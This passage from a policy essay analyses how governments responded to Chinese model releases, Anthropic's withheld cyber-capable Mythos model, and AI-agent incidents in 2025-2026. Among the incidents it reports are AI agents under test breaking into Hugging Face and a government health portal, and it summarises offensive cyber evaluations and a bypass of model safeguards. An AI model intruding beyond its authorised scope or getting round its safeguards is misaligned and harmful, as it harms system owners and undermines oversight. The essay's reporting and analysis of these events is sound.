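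The Commission's stated reason was that governments and the Parliament were unlikely to agree, though the timing suggests a reaction to R1 or to Vance's speech. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied yielding to American pressure and said the aim was to cut red tape and become more competitive. That aim predated R1. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of Europe's technology rules in a report for the Commission on the continent's weak competitiveness. Chatham House stresses the report's warning about Europe's difficulty in attracting investment.

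In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause to the AI Act, and the European Commission publicly refused. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The AI amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They moved the duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

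R1 probably gave European critics of regulation another example, but it explains neither decision well. The liability proposal had already stalled, and the Commission was still defending the AI Act's timetable five months after R1. Kimi K3 appeared eleven days before the delay took effect, too late to have caused it. Most of the delayed rules also apply to companies that use AI in hiring, banking or medicine. Delaying them saves those companies money but does little to help a European developer catch up with DeepSeek. The duties on general-purpose models, which would matter more to such a developer, began on schedule in August 2025.

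The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban followed an outcry in early 2026 over xAI's chatbot Grok, which users had used to undress people in photographs. Here a foreign company's product had visibly harmed Europeans, and lawmakers added a binding rule to a package meant mainly to ease others.

Italy's data protection authority also blocked DeepSeek's chatbot at the end of January 2025 because the company had not adequately explained how it used personal data. The authority could act within days because it already had this power, which it had used against ChatGPT in 2023.

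### How good Kimi K3 was

Newcomer's *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants* dates Kimi K3's release to 16 July 2026, while AP dates it to 17 July, which may reflect the time difference with Beijing. Moonshot published the model's parameters on 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) describes K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight model so far.

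K3 ranked first in a public comparison of models that write the visible part of websites, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* reported that Moonshot acknowledged K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 also had a smaller price advantage than earlier Chinese models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites an average cost of $0.94 per task for K3, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

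Official tests followed quickly. On 23 July the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome and measured how far a model got in turning each into a working attack. The second simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

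| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on browser flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Full control gained, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The comparison with the American models shows a large gap in ability, but not which model is more dangerous in practice, because the testers switched off the outer safeguards that protect the American models' public versions. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

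Soon after K3's release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind the best American models, with a median guess of six. Its preliminary score on an index that combines many benchmarks was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so people who had followed that trend had little reason to change their forecasts. K3 surprised people who had not followed the trend, or who had believed that a chip shortage would keep Chinese companies from getting this close.

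### Warnings, accusations and letters

David Sacks blamed politicians who were banning new data centres, adding state regulations and calling for federal agencies to approve frontier models in advance. He wanted the government to address risks "in a targeted way" and otherwise leave developers free to release what they built.

K3 is poor evidence that regulation had caused America to lose its lead. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, the RAISE Act had not taken effect, and SB 53 required disclosure but not approval. Moonshot itself worked under Chinese rules that require public chatbots to register and undergo security assessments. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that excessive American regulation was the reason. Sacks's argument is stronger as a warning about future regulation. Requiring approval before release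 could delay American models by months, and Mowshowitz estimated that their lead over K3 was only months.

Other officials blamed Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and hiding it. He also claimed it had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more of them in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction the company and add it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires American suppliers to get a licence.

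Moonshot attributed K3's gains to design changes and denied that they came from distillation. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results, and Mowshowitz believed it clearly contributed but accounted for far from all of them. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Anthropic knows its own traffic best, but it competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges can't show how much K3 learned from them.

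The accusation matters for policy because, if it is true, K3 demonstrated something different. If Chinese developers can produce such models independently, limits on American developers seem to have greater drawbacks. If they depend on copying American models and renting American chips, Washington can slow them by cutting off access. In that case, a faster American release would also give them a better model to copy.

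The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that officials considered going further, with sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. A group of 179 start-ups and founders then wrote to the administration to oppose a ban on foreign models. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* describes a second letter, organised by Nvidia, which also defended distillation as a widely used technique. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

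The signatories had commercial reasons for signing. Start-ups wanted cheap models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies earn money by hosting them. Sacks also opposed using the threat of regulation to scare American companies away from Chinese models, so he consistently resisted government restrictions on American and Chinese models alike. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

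### What Washington had decided by December 2026

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had neither blacklisted a Chinese developer over distillation nor adopted a general policy on the practice. Restrictions on government purchases and American companies' own technical defences partly substituted for such measures. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract its models' reasoning. In November officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

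The main binding measure was the November rule on renting restricted chips abroad. Sources told Reuters that losing all access to chips rented abroad could double the time between Moonshot's major releases to a year or more (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thought the pressure could eventually make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

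The chip rule had causes other than K3. Officials were already examining how Chinese firms obtained chips through foreign subsidiaries, and the rule came during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal weakened Nvidia, which had led the opposition to restrictions in July.

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after K3, which is hardly enough time to write such a bill. The bill would have barred states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand, a change with no obvious connection to a Chinese model.

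### Do restrictions on a rival replace safety rules?

The White House opposed state safety laws long before K3, so Washington's restrictions on Chinese AI did not replace safety rules for American AI that the White House would otherwise have adopted.

Some governments pursued both restrictions on rivals and safety rules. Hochul banned DeepSeek from New York's government devices in February 2025 and signed the RAISE Act that December. In Congress, some members worked on the FRONTIER Act while others tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Restrictions on a rival might make safety rules easier to pass, because a country with a larger lead has less reason to fear a delay. In September, Dario Amodei recommended combining the two.

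Restrictions still can't replace safety rules. They don't apply to American models, which were much better at attacking software in the official tests. They also can't recall K3, which anyone could download from 27 July. A ban on its use in the United States would not stop a foreign hacker from running it.

Capability demonstrations may also prompt the rival to set limits for its own reasons. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, with possible limits on the overseas use of "world-leading" models (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). An analyst quoted in the article thinks Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. If the draft takes effect, it could keep dangerous Chinese models off the open market more effectively than an American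 ban.

### The two releases compared

The table applies the four questions from the first section to both releases.

| Question | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the measure in progress? | Yes for the revoked order, SB 53 and Europe's effort to cut red tape | Yes for federal safety bills and the inquiry into chip access |
| Did decision-makers cite the demonstration? | Trump did, as a warning to industry | Kratsios and Bessent did, when they accused Moonshot and threatened sanctions |
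| What changed in the text? | Probably the action plan's support for open models and New York's draft clause on distillation | No safety provision that can be traced to K3 |
| How long did it take? | 6 months to the action plan, 11 to Trump's order against state laws | Days to the threats, 4 months to the chip rule |

Competition with China explains more of these decisions than either release does. Politicians used R1 and K3 to support positions they had already taken, and without them would have found other examples in the same rivalry. R1's clearest effect was on attitudes to open-weight models. K3 did more to draw attention to how Chinese developers obtained chips and training data, partly because Kratsios's accusation gave officials a company to blame.

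Diplomacy with Beijing limited the US response to both models. A government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration had not done so by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). A month later, Bessent threatened to put Moonshot on the same list. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials correctly expected no hard measures before then.

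## Claude Mythos Preview and pre-release testing, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026, three months before Kimi K3, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because it was too good at breaking into software. The announcement surprised both Washington and Beijing. Anthropic was a domestic company to the American government but a rival to China, the European Union and competing AI companies, so we can compare how they reacted to the same event.

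### What Mythos could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

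Attackers could use the same skills, and Anthropic expected other developers' models to have them soon. It therefore gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It planned to release models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards. Anthropic presented Mythos mainly as a demonstration of danger, but also described Mythos as another reason for America and its allies to stay well ahead in AI.

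Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos and described its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step network attack like the one in the Kimi K3 tests, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Here too the network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

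Some analysts doubted that Mythos was exceptional. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration considers mandatory pre-release vetting of AI models* mentions studies in which cheaper models were about as good as Mythos at finding flaws. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos did about as well as other frontier models on AISI's easier exercises. These results are compatible with AISI's main finding because Mythos stood out in long, multi-step attacks, which tests of single flaws don't measure.

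The stronger objection is that Mythos's lead was brief. By late May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both models substantially exceeded that trend (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Mythos was therefore an early example of a general advance, which makes a rule for one company's model hard to justify but strengthens the case for a rule that covers every developer.

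### From mandatory review to a voluntary draft

The Trump administration was already working on AI security when Anthropic announced Mythos, which sped up the work, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. David Sacks had left his White House post in March. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, took charge of the effort and met Dario Amodei on 17 April.

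Unnamed officials then told the New York Times that the White House was considering having the government review new models before release. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even so, officials described a system that would let the government see models early but not block them.

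Officials disagreed over how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, and Wiles publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.

By the third week of May, the draft order set out a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Lee (2026) notes in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that the draft expressly ruled out penalties, licences and advance approval. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony when some of the executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington.

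### Who stopped the draft, and with which arguments

Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). This is the jeopardy argument applied to a voluntary test, with the precaution treated as something that might endanger the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* would suggest the opposite, since in its model a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions, and Mythos had just shown how strong the American lead was.

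Sacks, who still had influence with the president, made the most detailed case against the draft. He had attended briefings on it that week and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system in practice and delay new models, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. The first objection depends on how long the tests take and whether companies feel free to refuse. The second would apply to almost any safety measure, however mild, because a later government can always make it stricter.

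Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, reportedly called Trump too. Musk disputed this account, writing that he didn't know what was in the order and spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign it, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Meta also disputed it, saying Zuckerberg and Trump spoke only after that decision. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that industry opponents had also worked through officials at the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff.

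If the reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the strongest cyber models, supported testing while two competitors opposed it, much as France and Germany resisted European rules on behalf of developers that hoped to catch up. But the order would also have changed little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they had agreed in 2024 to let the government's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models.

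China was only one of the reasons for the delay. One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation". Others in the industry asked why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws, and whether companies could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days.

More than 60 Trump supporters, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release.

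### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. Senior aides had persuaded him that the government could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a report posted on a University of Georgia website. The main change shortened the testing window from 90 days to 30. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the order as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

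The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies 60 days to design "a voluntary framework". Under it, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Much of the press described this as 30 days before public release, but partners can get a model long before the public does. Anthropic's partners had Mythos while the public did not, so under this wording the government's 30 days would have come before the partners' access.

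The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order has no equivalent test for whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

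The order's firm duties fall on the government. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise defending their own systems and required the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. It invites, but does not require, developers of the models that made these defences necessary to participate.

Both leading companies asked for more than the order's voluntary testing. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and whistleblower protection. Amodei asked for mandatory testing by a qualified third party on 10 June. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had business reasons as well as safety ones, because large companies can more easily afford testing and cheap Chinese models might lose access to the American market.

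The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still secret on 13 October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### The directive of 5 June and the suspension of foreign access

Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security directive, NSPM-11. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that a national security mission depends on.

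Some policy experts saw NSPM-11 as a response to a dispute that began before Mythos. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A limit on use that a developer writes into a contract is binding because a court can enforce it. NSPM-11 therefore made one kind of safety commitment less binding in the same week that the order created a voluntary one.

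On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version with stronger safeguards and was on general sale. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

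The government gave Anthropic no written details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said its review found that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

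The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns that led to the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while it cut off close allies from an American model.

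On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the legal reason as a new evaluation of "diversion risks". In export law, this is the risk that a product will reach someone who shouldn't have it.

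The controls restricted who could use the models, which is a different question from whether a model is safe. While the controls were in force, American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, and only Anthropic's decision to switch the models off stopped an American hacker from doing so.

### How Beijing responded

Some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek" moment, a reminder that American companies were still ahead, according to Thorbecke in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Beijing feared an attack with models like Mythos and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes, according to *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* in The Business Times.

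Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 15 May, while Washington was still arguing over its draft order. No binding limit on AI followed. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that an official dialogue might begin before that month's AI conference in Shanghai, and suggested that the two sides start by exchanging information about risks. The two governments did not announce a dialogue until September.

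China's most definite step was to tell people to stop using Anthropic's products. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early July Beijing called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a security back door. MacCarthy adds that the authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models. China had never approved these models and Anthropic did not officially serve Chinese users, but the authorities had tolerated many researchers and companies using them through foreign intermediaries. The instruction protected China against a foreign company but placed no requirements on Chinese developers.

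A second measure might have restricted Chinese developers. On 7 July Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's best models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) notes that the limits could cover both open-weight and closed models, including unreleased ones. Park describes one version in which basic open models would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would face a security review, and companies might have to keep the most sensitive ones from foreign users.

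These were only discussions, with no published text, and Moonshot still released Kimi K3's parameters worldwide on 27 July. Around the same time, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, proposed that access to a model should depend on its power and risks, which was at most a signal of official thinking. The ministry's draft export ban followed in October.

Washington's reaction to Mythos may have mattered more to this plan than Mythos itself. The talks took place in the month after the United States restricted foreign access, and Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a similar power. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, also describes the proposal as mirroring the American controls, but stresses Beijing's worry about what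 China's own models could do. Each government was moving to keep its strongest models away from the other. If both did so, fewer dangerous open-weight models would circulate, but neither country would have made any commitment to the other.

Chinese companies profited from the suspension. Shortly after Anthropic switched off its models, Zhipu announced it would release its most advanced model openly, and its shares rose sharply. American restrictions thus helped promote open-weight models.

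### Europe, Britain and Illinois

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later because of the American controls. The AI Act already set binding duties for the most powerful models, but those duties apply when a company puts a model on the European market, so they probably gave the EU little power over a model that its developer was withholding.

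Europeans drew lessons more about their dependence on foreign technology than about safety. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also called for more independent suppliers. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. The scheme would not impose requirements on the models' developers.

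Britain responded with measurement and advice. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, but none of this guidance bound Anthropic. Britain had more information than most governments because Anthropic had voluntarily given AISI early access.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, an AI safety act, on 6 July, three months after Anthropic's announcement. A month earlier, members of Congress from both parties had circulated a draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury.

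The evidence that Mythos influenced the Illinois law is circumstantial. Semafor reported in May, without naming a state, that OpenAI was campaigning for state AI rules with the White House's permission. California and New York had provided templates for a state law before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. The best test would be to compare the bill's text before and after 7 April. New duties concerning cyber capabilities, or models that a company uses but doesn't sell, would suggest that Mythos had an effect.

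### A policy reversal or control case by case?

The evidence that Mythos influenced the American order is stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K3 influenced any safety rule. Work on AI security was already in progress, but it moved faster after 7 April and led to the order eight weeks later. The order doesn't name Mythos, but its content fits the demonstration closely because it covers cyber capabilities and leaves out the other dangers that AI companies test for. The demonstration did not lead to a duty for developers. The table sorts the main American and Chinese measures by their legal force.

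| Measure | Status | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| American order, 2 June | Executive order | Voluntary testing, no penalty for refusing |
| NSPM-11, 5 June | President's instruction to agencies | Possible loss of government contracts |
| Foreign-access controls, 12 to 30 June | Directive under export law | Binding, but on Anthropic alone |
| Illinois SB 315, 6 July | State law | Binding where it applies |
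| Chinese warnings about Anthropic, July | Official instruction to users | None for Chinese developers |
| Chinese limits on foreign access, July | Press report of talks | None yet |

One reading of these events is that Mythos reversed a deregulatory policy. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day in office, and 16 months later he was asking to see new models before release. Chatham House observes that the government was regulating powerful AI in a way it had previously indicated it wouldn't. Lee concluded in late May, when the draft order seemed to have been abandoned, that the administration's dislike of regulation had outweighed the demonstration. Trump signed an order four days later, which weakens Lee's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because the order was milder than the draft.

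The other reading is that Mythos led to case-by-case control by the executive, without a general safety duty. MacCarthy calls this a "de-facto licensing regime". In the spring, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cites, but it did not apply the same scrutiny to GPT-5.5. In late June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration, and Anthropic was in such a conflict at the time.

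The second reading fits the evidence better. The government became more willing to intervene, but a developer could not look up what it had to do, and the government could drop a restriction as quickly as it had imposed one. Sacks had warned that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. Within weeks the government imposed something close to licensing, but it did so through export law, which the order's promise of no mandatory licensing didn't cover.

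## Accidents with AI agents and the US–China talks, July to December 2026

Anthropic chose when and how to reveal Mythos, but the next demonstration was unplanned. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks online with little supervision. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Other laboratories disclosed similar incidents.

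These incidents demonstrated danger, and officials in Washington had no foreign rival to blame, since the agents belonged to an American company and Hugging Face is American too. If Deborah Stone is right that the choice of culprit points to the remedy, the incidents should have favoured domestic rules more than Kimi K3 did. But the effects of the two are hard to separate, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, within a day of K3's release, and every American measure that autumn followed both events.

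### What changed in American rules

The firmest result was a California law on independent AI auditors, enacted on 9 September. State legislators had been working on outside checks since February 2025, when they introduced two bills. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have made auditors register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest. In their 2025 versions, neither bill required developers to hire an auditor. The break-in may have won votes for this kind of rule in August 2026, but the bills were almost a year and a half old by then.

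The main federal result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is a voluntary commitment that no court can enforce. It came eleven weeks after the break-in. In that time, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and some companies paused parts of their work, and either could have done as much as the break-in to bring about the accord.

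An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in, so the disclosure did not prompt it. The inquiry itself binds no company, but it can end in a consent order, a settlement that a company must obey or pay fines. That would create a binding duty without a new law.

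The FRONTIER Act, which was still not law on 2 December, came as soon after Hugging Face's disclosure as it did after K3, so the incident can hardly have shaped the original bill either. Trahan's November additions, on incident reporting and on AI systems that help build new models, fit the summer's accidents far better than anything about K3. That fit is only circumstantial evidence, though, and the California and New York laws already included incident reporting.

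| Measure | Place on the ladder | In progress before the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on AI auditors, 9 September | Domestic law | Yes, the bills dated from February 2025 |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Voluntary commitment | No public sign of it |
| Trade commission's inquiry, confirmed 30 September | None yet | Probably, since it began before OpenAI's disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | None yet | Almost certainly, but Trahan's additions came later |

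Some Democrats wanted to go much further. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer about losing control of the technology. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

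### From New York to the September summit

Talks with China on AI moved faster than Congress, but they also began before the accidents. On 19 May China's foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By 21 July officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

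The two sides put their trade negotiators in charge of the AI talks. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was because the trade teams already had the most regular and stable channel. The commentary predicted that the talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he announced that the dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Relations over AI were otherwise poor, as Lim and Kok (2026) describe in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Twelve days before the meeting, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with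 their government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

Trump and Xi approved an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents at their summit in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments put them in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them as the seventh of eight results and says the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which has almost the same wording but says "SI", for super intelligence. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Neither text limits what a company or an army may build.

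The leaders described the purpose of the talks differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. His foreign minister said the two leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to jointly prevent misuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The two sides also differed over the name. Trump claimed that Xi liked "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

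### What the incident channel would need

The summer's accidents strengthen the case for a channel like the 1963 hotline. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was unintended.

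The September texts left out most of the details it needs to work. Berkowitz notes that they don't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

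Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Such a requirement is the most direct route from the talks to a binding commitment. California and New York require incident reports, but these go to the states, so Washington would need a federal reporting requirement or an arrangement with the states. Even California's 24-hour limit for emergencies would be slow for an intrusion under way in another country.

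The channel requires little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it is based on shared vulnerability and could work without strategic trust. In the trust model, a country loses little if it reports honestly and its rival stays silent, so its threshold for taking part is low. It still loses something, because a report about an escaped agent can reveal what its developer was testing. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The risk of revealing such information is a mild form of the problem Coe and Vaynman found with inspections.

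It is also unclear whether anyone would answer a message sent through the AI channel. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. As of 19 November, the governments had still not settled the details of the channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

### What Beijing rejected in September

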